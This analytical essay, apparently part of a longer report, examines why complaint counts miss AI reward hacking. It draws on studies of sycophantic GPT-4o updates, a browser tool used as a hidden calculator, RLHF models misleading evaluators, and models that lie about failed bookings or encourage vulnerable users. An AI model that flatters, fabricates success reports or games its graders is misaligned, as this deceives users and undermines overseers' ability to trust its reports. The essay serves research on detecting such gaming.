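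A search by tone, like the one in the Cider study, would miss about a quarter of the messages in which a user first disputed a false claim. Subtracting the later messages from the total leaves 188 of these first challenges, of which 139, or 74%, registered as dissatisfied. The search would also flag nearly 18% of ordinary messages, most of which probably have nothing to do with false reports.

The users made all of these objections to the agent, and researchers can see them only because the users published their logs. How often the same users complained to Anthropic or OpenAI is unknown, but it was surely far less often than they corrected the agent.

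### Merged fixes that did not deliver

Pull requests offer another test of agents' work, because a project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, selected 1,262 pull requests that claimed to make software faster or less wasteful from a set of 71,677 written by agents. The selected pull requests came from six agents and covered 582 projects. Maintainers had merged 57% of the pull requests they had closed.

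The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement by the study's criterion, three improved performance less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Maintainers had accepted 12 fixes (40%) that fell short of the agent's claims. The sample is small and includes only fixes that changed a test, so the share among all merged fixes could be quite different.

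A merge does not prove that a claim fooled an expert reviewer, because an expert may not have checked it. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most pull requests from agents receive no human review. They also describe a typical case in which an agent reported cutting a calendar calculation from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. One maintainer proposed a stricter limit for the accompanying performance test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the agent opened it, but nobody reported rerunning the measurement.

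It is especially hard for users to notice whether a fix improved performance. A program that returns the right answer looks the same whether or not the fix made it faster, and run times vary from one run to the next for reasons unrelated to the code. Only 11% of the 1,262 fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Users are unlikely to complain that a program is no faster than it was last week, so almost all of these fixes would appear as successes in a complaint count.

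Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover. The hard-coded area function had the same weakness, but in these fixes it may be only an oversight in rewriting the code.

Rejections were no more informative. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of them. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had reported a measurement and confirmed only 6 of the claims, though this was a pilot with three runs each, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. The best predictors of a merge were the agent's track record in the project and how often the project had merged other agent work. Fixes that came with tests were not accepted more often. If a company trained an agent on merges, the training signal would largely reflect which projects already trusted that agent.

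### When a false report is gaming

An agent can write a false report for reasons unrelated to its training signal. It may misread truncated output, lose track of which copy of the project it is working on, or infer too much from a passing test. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of the self-reporting episodes. A false report is gaming only if it scores well on the signal the model was trained on, and session logs don't include those scores.

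Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and the appearance of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. This hypothesis is reasonable and has precedent. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what an agent would see after each action. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. How well such assurances work depends on the judge. In other tests Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed, persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

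Yang and colleagues propose giving an evaluator the same piece of work with an overstated report, an accurate one and one that hedges too much. The grade for the work should stay the same, and only the grade for the report should change. If a company ran this experiment on the graders it uses in training and the overstated report earned the highest reward, it would have found an incentive for models to overstate their results.

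The company would still have to show that the model had responded to the incentive. It could compare versions of the model saved during training to see whether false claims of success became more common as the reward rose, while real success on the same tasks did not keep pace. A stronger test would be to train a second copy with a grader that checks claims against the records. A lower rate of false reports in that copy would be strong evidence that the original grader had caused the behavior. Both tests require access to the training process, which users and most outside researchers don't have for commercial models.

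A false report might also be an indirect result of gaming. In November 2025, CyberScoop reported on an experiment in which researchers from Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere taught a model to cheat on coding exercises by passing tests without solving the underlying problems. The model became less honest in other areas as well. An agent could therefore have learned to cheat on tests and then begun to write false reports, even if no grader had ever rewarded one. Users would make the same complaint either way, but a developer that responded by fixing how it graded reports would not have removed the cause.

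## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: gamed behavior that users rated well

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, often pleases users, unlike hard-coded tests and false reports, which annoy those who discover them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version before launch had liked it, but it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

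### How thumbs became part of the reward

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each after further training. In the reinforcement-learning stage, OpenAI scores each answer with separate reward signals for whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects which kinds of answer the model becomes more likely to give.

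The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also aimed to make better use of fresher data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was.

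An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69, so training still favors frankness. At 60%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training favors flattery. Several changes that are each harmless alone could together make training favor flattery.

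If OpenAI is right about the cause, this was a clear case of gaming, with users' ratings as part of the proxy reward. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would be the natural test, but OpenAI has not published such a test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, similarly reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

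It is also unclear whether thumbs ratings were a new training signal. OpenAI's first account describes them as a routine part of training, while its second presents them as an addition. Commenting on the second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings as a reward for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. He also thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over its testers.

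### What the tests showed before the launch

OpenAI tests a new version of a model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and has experienced staff spend time talking to it. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, usage and choices between two answers shown side by side.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. In the A/B tests, users preferred answers from the version employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

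The testers who talked to the model were less happy. OpenAI writes that some of them felt its behavior was slightly off and worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user, and three employees told them that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the Times account suggests that some staff had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's post implies.

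OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, and users began to complain right away. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reports that when one Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you". Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

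Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, noticed the complaints on Friday, April 25, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). On Sunday, April 27, he wrote publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

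According to OpenAI's second account, staff also spent two days over the weekend monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and by Sunday the model clearly wasn't meeting expectations. The account does not specify the signals or whether the share of thumbs-down ratings rose. In its first account, OpenAI thanks everyone who spoke up but does not say how much their posts counted in the decision.

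Public criticism was probably the main reason OpenAI rolled back the update, because users' ratings had favored the same model shortly before. Internal ratings could still have worsened over the weekend, because praise that feels pleasant in one answer may become annoying by the twentieth. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

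The flattery began before this update. Users had been commenting on a change in ChatGPT's tone since March, according to The Hustle's *Sycophancy is making bots too nice*. On April 18, a week before the rollout was complete, one user called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman*. These users were talking to a late-March version that employees called GG.

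GG was also the version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the April changes but brought back a model that users had been criticizing for weeks. If OpenAI first used the thumbs signal as a reward in the April update, that signal cannot fully explain the sycophancy, because GG was already sycophantic without it.

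OpenAI acted on HH within about three days, but users had complained about GG for roughly a month without a rollback. People probably complain more about a sudden jump in flattery than about a steady amount of it, because after a jump they can compare the new behavior with the old.

Public posts did not always name the right model either. One that Entrepreneur reproduces, dated April 27, complains that GPT-4.1, a different model, is far too cheery. Anyone estimating the effect of the GPT-4o update by counting posts about flattery that weekend would have had to exclude that post.

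### Why the ratings and the posts disagreed

A thumbs rating is one person's judgment of one answer. Someone who describes a business plan and is told it is excellent has little reason to press thumbs-down, because the plan may well be excellent. Showing two answers to the same request side by side does not solve this, because the more flattering one may look better informed.

Public posts let readers compare ChatGPT's answers to many different people. When it praises a sensible plan, a bad plan and a joke in the same terms, readers can see that the praise doesn't depend on how good the idea is. Some posters had deliberately tested the model with ideas they knew were poor, so they already knew what an honest answer would be. OpenAI's testers had a similar advantage because they spent a long time with the model and saw its responses to many requests.

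A later study of Reddit posts supports this explanation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025, to study how people recognized sycophancy. Some users noticed the same stock praise in answer after answer. Others asked about work whose quality they already knew, put the same prompt to a rival model, compared versions of ChatGPT, or rephrased a question and saw the answer reverse. One user proposed weak business ideas for his startup to see whether the model would object, and it supported them all. Nearly all of these methods need more than one answer, or knowledge the user had before asking.

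Comparing versions from memory is unreliable. One user in the study said that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable after May. This conflicts with the record, because the sycophantic version GG was in use for most of April and OpenAI restored it at the end of the month. Later updates may have changed the model again.

The ratings and the posts may also have differed because they came from different people. A/B testers are users who happen to get the new version, whereas people who post about a chatbot's personality tend to use it a lot and have strong opinions about it. An average can hide strong objections from a small group. If 60 users in 100 mildly prefer the new version, 35 mildly prefer the old one and 5 strongly dislike the new one, the new version wins the test by 60 to 40.

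The number of users also affects whether complaints get noticed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account. If one in 100,000 of them had posted a complaint, that would have made 5,000 posts, enough to attract reporters. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, the same rate would produce one post, which nobody would connect with the test.

Public posts revealed the pattern, but they are weak evidence of how common it was, because people share the most absurd answers and, once a joke catches on, others provoke the model to get their own. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussion they collected expressed serious concern about sycophancy. But they found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so the figure does not apply to the forum as a whole, let alone to ChatGPT's users.

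### What people prefer when everyone rates

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) reports experiments in which every participant rated the answers, and sycophantic answers scored higher. Unrepresentative raters therefore seem insufficient to explain the April mistake, even though few users press the rating buttons.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of prompts, 11,587 in all:

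- **Requests for advice** (3,027). The models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did, from a human baseline of 39%.
- **Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole** (2,000). People ask there whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the researchers chose posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- **Statements about harmful acts** (6,560), such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

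In the headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) attributes this figure to the first two collections, and the paper's charts show each model's difference from the human baseline, so the 49% is apparently a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On requests for advice, the models would then have endorsed the user in about 87% of cases (39 + 48), not 58% (39 × 1.49).

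The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. For requests for advice, the median model's rate is based on only 885 answers, or 29% of the prompts. In most of its answers, the model neither explicitly endorsed nor rejected the user's action, so the share of flattering answers depends on how one counts those.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how sycophantic answers affect the people who read them. In the first (804 people), participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the crowd had found them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions in a warm or a machine-like style. The second (801 people) used the same design with neutral wording, and the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third (800 people), participants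 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight turns.

Participants who received sycophantic answers rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions, and they trusted it more. In the live chat, quality ratings rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is modest, but a large A/B test would easily detect it, and it would count in the new model's favor.

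The same participants became more convinced that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. The effects were smallest in the live chat experiment, which was closest to real use. Neither a neutral style nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI reduced the effect on these judgments.

Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford University. It interprets this as a sign that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. That seems right for most of them, though equal ratings could hide a few who noticed. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often used neutral, academic language. When a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model wrote that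 his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

The experiments have limits as evidence about ratings in ordinary use. Participants rated a conversation they had just finished, and nobody checked whether they came back or still thought well of the advice a month later. The experiments also compared endorsement with criticism, because readers often took neutral answers as approval when the researchers tried them. Some of the preference for sycophantic answers may be dislike of criticism. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered the live-chat participants toward ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, where opinions are easier to sway.

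### The dispute over the human baseline

In July 2026, *Science* published a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agrees that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy but doubts the comparison with humans. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the main objection, which is that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not show how people behave in real social situations, where they too are likely to flatter. Meng adds that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

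In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, sometimes all at once. They had compared the models with third parties with no stake in the dispute, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. They say it is still unknown whether the judgments of friends and relatives would be closer to those of the models.

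Meng's objection applies much more to the 49% figure than to the experiments. If friends flatter as much as chatbots do, the models are not unusually sycophantic. But the experiments compared one AI answer with another, so the finding that people rate flattering answers higher does not depend on how much friends flatter.

A person who wants comfort after a bad day may get it from an agreeable answer. Noshin and colleagues found that users who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought such answers. An agreeable answer is gamed only if it fails to serve the user's goal, and that goal may not be clear from the conversation. An auditor who counted every agreeable answer as gamed would therefore overestimate how common gaming is.

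### What few complaints mean when the answer pleases

A developer that sees few complaints about sycophancy can't conclude that it is rare. The people best placed to complain are those who received the flattering answers, and on average they liked those answers better. In the complaint equation, the noticing rate is low because the answers seem objective, and users who do notice may not mind.

Complaints can fall as flattery spreads if users complain less often about flattering answers than about frank ones. Suppose that users complain about 1% of frank answers and 0.6% of flattering ones, with 0.1 percentage points of the latter coming from users who notice the flattery and 0.5 from other causes. If 10% of answers are flattering, the complaint rate is 0.1 × 0.6% + 0.9 × 1% = 0.96%. If half are, it is 0.80%. Flattery has become five times as common, but a developer who tracks only complaints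 would see an improvement of about a sixth.

Training on user ratings makes them even weaker evidence, because thumbs-down ratings should then become rarer whether the answers get better or only more agreeable. A developer could keep one channel, such as support messages, out of training and check whether the feedback there changes along with the ratings. That would reveal some kinds of gaming, but not flattery that pleases people in every channel.

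OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may help if the company asks people later how the advice turned out. If it counts how often they return, it will probably repeat the mistake, because HH had done well on daily return, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. OpenAI also announced an opt-in test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. This looks more promising, because these volunteers are more likely to try the model on questions whose answers they know.

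In March 2025, before ChatGPT's flattery drew wide public criticism, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these emails put the new behavior "on our radar". The emails were a warning, but a system that counts complaints would have missed them because they were praise.

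Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. Later in 2025 it examined a statistical sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these signs, so it is not an estimate of sycophancy. But the sample included people who were delighted with ChatGPT and would never have complained. To measure sycophancy this way, a developer would have to sample conversations at random and have someone other than the user judge the advice.

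## Gaming that people could not see: a ChatGPT shortcut and three training experiments

OpenAI has since begun using language models instead of people to judge random samples of ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this for an unreleased model. OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, deletes the model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often a judging model finds misbehavior. After release, it runs the same judges on the new model's real conversations. One behavior it tracked was a kind of gaming in GPT-5.1 that users had little chance of noticing.

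### A calculator presented as a web search

GPT-5.1 Thinking, which ChatGPT users had from November 2025, could look things up with a browser tool. Sometimes it used the tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as a form of reward hacking. If a user asked what a year of heating would cost, the model might use the tool to multiply a price it remembered from training by a typical consumption, then write as if it had looked the price up. The arithmetic would be right, but the price would not have come from a current source, and nothing in the answer would reveal that.

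Each judge was a copy of GPT-5 Thinking that read the model's full reasoning as well as its answer. Users cannot read that reasoning because OpenAI does not make it public.

OpenAI had already reported the behavior in research from December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether an audit could have caught it before release. They had GPT-5.1 answer conversations from the months when its predecessor was in use, and their automated audit found the shortcut. The shortcut was the only significant new kind of misaligned behavior that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. They call the result limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, because it rests on one fairly common behavior and they ran the test after the fact.

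The frequency of the shortcut varied widely between models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes GPT-5.1's rate as the highest of any misaligned behavior on its chart. On the same chart, GPT-5.4 presented fabricated facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 answers, so GPT-5.1 presumably took the shortcut more often than that, in at least one answer in 310. GPT-5.2 took the shortcut in 11.0 of every 100,000 answers, and GPT-5.4 in 35.2.

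The simulation had forecast a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but judging real conversations after release gave a figure of 35.2. Based on the forecast, OpenAI would have expected the shortcut almost to vanish, but it became three times as common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attributed most of the error to their test setup, which did not reproduce ChatGPT's environment closely enough. A simulated audit can evidently discover a new kind of gaming and still be badly wrong about how common it is.

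Finding rare behavior also takes a very large sample. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 answers, an auditor would have to read about 2,800 answers to expect a single example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers drew about 700,000 conversations and calculated that any new behavior affecting at least 2.86 answers in 100,000 would almost certainly appear ten times or more. They assumed that their audit would recognize any behavior that appeared ten times. The calculation is sound, but the assumption is strong because an automated judge can also miss examples. The sample also left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

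Another OpenAI count shows how much the measured rate depends on the judge and the definition. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, reports that the model was deceptive 1.6% of the time in real traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1. That figure came from monitors that read the model's reasoning during A/B tests before release, and it covers reward hacking, invented facts and false claims about tools, among other things. Adding up the eight comparable categories in the 2026 paper gives at most 0.95% for the same model.

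It is less clear why GPT-5.1 learned the shortcut. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially", which suggests that something in training rewarded searching, but neither their post nor the paper identifies the signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so the model may have earned credit for opening the web tool without having to find and cite sources. This is a guess, and the classification of the behavior as gaming relies on OpenAI's own account.

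The paper and the two posts don't mention any user complaints. There may have been some, but the user in the heating example has little to complain about. A user who asked for the source and got none might report a missing citation, but whoever sorted the reports would probably file it with ordinary errors, under background complaints.

Outsiders may be able to find such behavior without ChatGPT's logs. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 took the shortcut about as often as it did in real use. But outsiders would not have the model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the judge but still supplied the record of tool use, their forecasts for misaligned behavior were off by an average factor of 4.0 instead of 3.6. Forecasts for answers that concealed the model's uncertainty worsened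 much more, because a judge can hardly detect such concealment without knowing what the model was unsure about.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accepted

ChatGPT's traffic cannot show whether training made errors harder for people to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known correct answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train a chatbot on people's opinions. People judge a set of answers, a separate model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that this model scores highly. The reward is therefore a prediction of human approval, which is itself only a stand-in for correctness.

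In the reading comprehension task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program for a stated problem, and the program was correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used open models with seven billion parameters, which were small even then.

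For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward that way. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the set.

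People then judged answers that the models gave before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For reading, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their own. Everyone earned more for a correct judgment. The table shows what changed:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
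|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became better at winning approval, but their correctness barely changed. With the reward from similar arguments, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

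The last column gives the noticing rate n almost directly, since evaluators who accept 41.0% of wrong answers reject the other 59.0%. Training on approval lowered the rejection rate from 59.0% to 34.9% in one reading experiment, from 53.3% to 29.8% in the other, and from 70.4% to 52.1% for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop did not come from a change in which questions it failed. The true noticing rates were probably lower still, because the researchers counted undecided evaluators as having rejected the answer.

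The evaluators took at least as much care with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most evaluators, 71% and 76% of them in the reading experiments and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, however, the programming result barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

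Wen and colleagues read the answers to see what training had changed. The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, for instance favoring one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. Many passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

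A further experiment suggests that the approval reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

An earlier automated detection method scored 99.3% at picking out the bad programs of a deliberately sabotaged model, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. It did hardly better than guessing on the wrong programs from this experiment. A developer who tests a detector only on planted faults may therefore overrate it.

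The programming result is less surprising given that the researchers designed the reward to resemble the evaluators' habits. The model was trained to pass two simple tests, and its programs then got past evaluators who wrote a few simple tests to check them. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the evaluators themselves. But commercial training can produce the same overlap between the reward and users' checks, as with the hard-coded area function.

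The time limits make it hard to apply the percentages to real users. Someone who relies on a program for a month will run into faults that a ten-minute review misses, and someone with an afternoon to read the passage would surely make fewer mistakes. But the evaluators also had advantages over users, since they knew that some answers were wrong, earned money for spotting them, and could see the rival answer in the reading task. Real users could therefore notice errors more or less often than the evaluators did. The drop in noticing rates after training is better evidence than the rates themselves, because the same kinds of people judged both models under the same conditions.

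### A model that singled out 2 users in 100

Unlike Wen and colleagues' model, a chatbot that learns from its own users has information about who will judge it, because the person who will rate the answer has just written the message. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who later worked on OpenAI's audits, studied this problem with colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, collected ratings and trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

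The simulated users brought four kinds of request, and in each the model learned something harmful:

- A user with a self-destructive urge, such as drug use, wanted support for it. The model learned to encourage the urge.
- A user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip.
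- A user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- A user asked a political question that gave away their opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The model had behaved almost faultlessly at the start, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

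In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people value hard truths. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore had most users in those conversations give sensible ratings, while a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their urges and gave everyone else proper advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at still smaller shares.

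Average ratings would not expose such a model. If 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers both before and after training, while the 2 vulnerable users go from 30% to 90%, the average rises from 79.0% to 80.2%, which looks to the developer like a small improvement. Complaints would not expose the model either, because the users it harms like its answers. A reviewer who tests it by posing as an ordinary user would get good advice every time.

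Standard tests failed for a similar reason, as their questions did not contain the personal details that triggered the behavior. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, even when all the simulated users had rewarded bad answers. When 2% of the users had done so, the small remaining differences disappeared.

A random audit of real conversations has a better chance. A sample of 100 users would include two vulnerable ones on average, and none about 13% of the time, but the auditor would also have to recognize the harm. Language models acting as judges could recognize the encouragement of harmful urges and the extreme political agreement, which were blatant. They often missed the subtler harm in the bookings and in the advice on harmful actions. Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal the harm, because when the researchers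 let the model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The booking case is the most relevant to complaints. A traveler who hears that the flight is booked has good reason to give a thumbs-up, and will find out only later, perhaps at the airport, that it was not. The complaint would be strong, but it would reach the airline or customer support long after the rating had gone into training, and that delay alone is enough for the model to be rewarded.

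Williams, Carroll and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who give up on a trip never discover a missing ticket, so the filter had replaced a behavior that people would eventually have reported with one that they almost certainly would not. Mixing in safety training data did not work well either, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer.

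All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. They also had the model that wrote the users' backgrounds hint that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but they report that the result holds without this hint. They concede that the setup for advice on harmful actions was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and then rated more generously.

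The experiment shows what training can do if a small group of users rates in this way. It can't show how many real users rate this way, or whether a company's other reward signals would outweigh their ratings. Real ratings are also far scarcer than simulated ones. But a product with hundreds of millions of users could collect many ratings from 2% of them, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have much more information about a user than one short description.

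### Hearts, and gaming in plain sight

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained a chatbot on a signal from real users. They considered signals such as thumbs, the tone of the user's next message and whether the user came back the next day, and chose the love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. Hearts are rare, but Meta's service produces enough of them to train on. They also correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users stay, and their meaning is hard to mistake.

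A heart shows that the user was pleased, but not whether the answer was good or just charming, and a signal made only of hearts can't record complaints. A model trained too hard on it would probably become gushing and sign off with endearments. Every user could see this gaming. They would find it funny or tiresome, some would post examples, and an employee who read a few answers would recognize the problem at once. Meta's researchers check a candidate signal partly by looking at what the resulting model produces.

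Visible gaming of this sort has a long history. Wen and colleagues describe a 2017 system that was trained on a standard score for summaries and learned to write barely readable ones. Readers could see the problem without complaint statistics, and they can reject a bad summary, which limits the harm. ChatGPT's flattery was harder to spot in a single answer.

Checking a sample of outputs does not reveal the gaming in the calculator case, the missing-bookings case or the programs from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples are also human, so the model may mislead them in the same way.

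### How training on approval lowers the noticing rate

Over many rounds, training in these cases increasingly selects for gaming that raters can't recognize. It makes gamed answers rarer when raters see through them and score them low, but it keeps the ones raters accept, which score as well as sound answers. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

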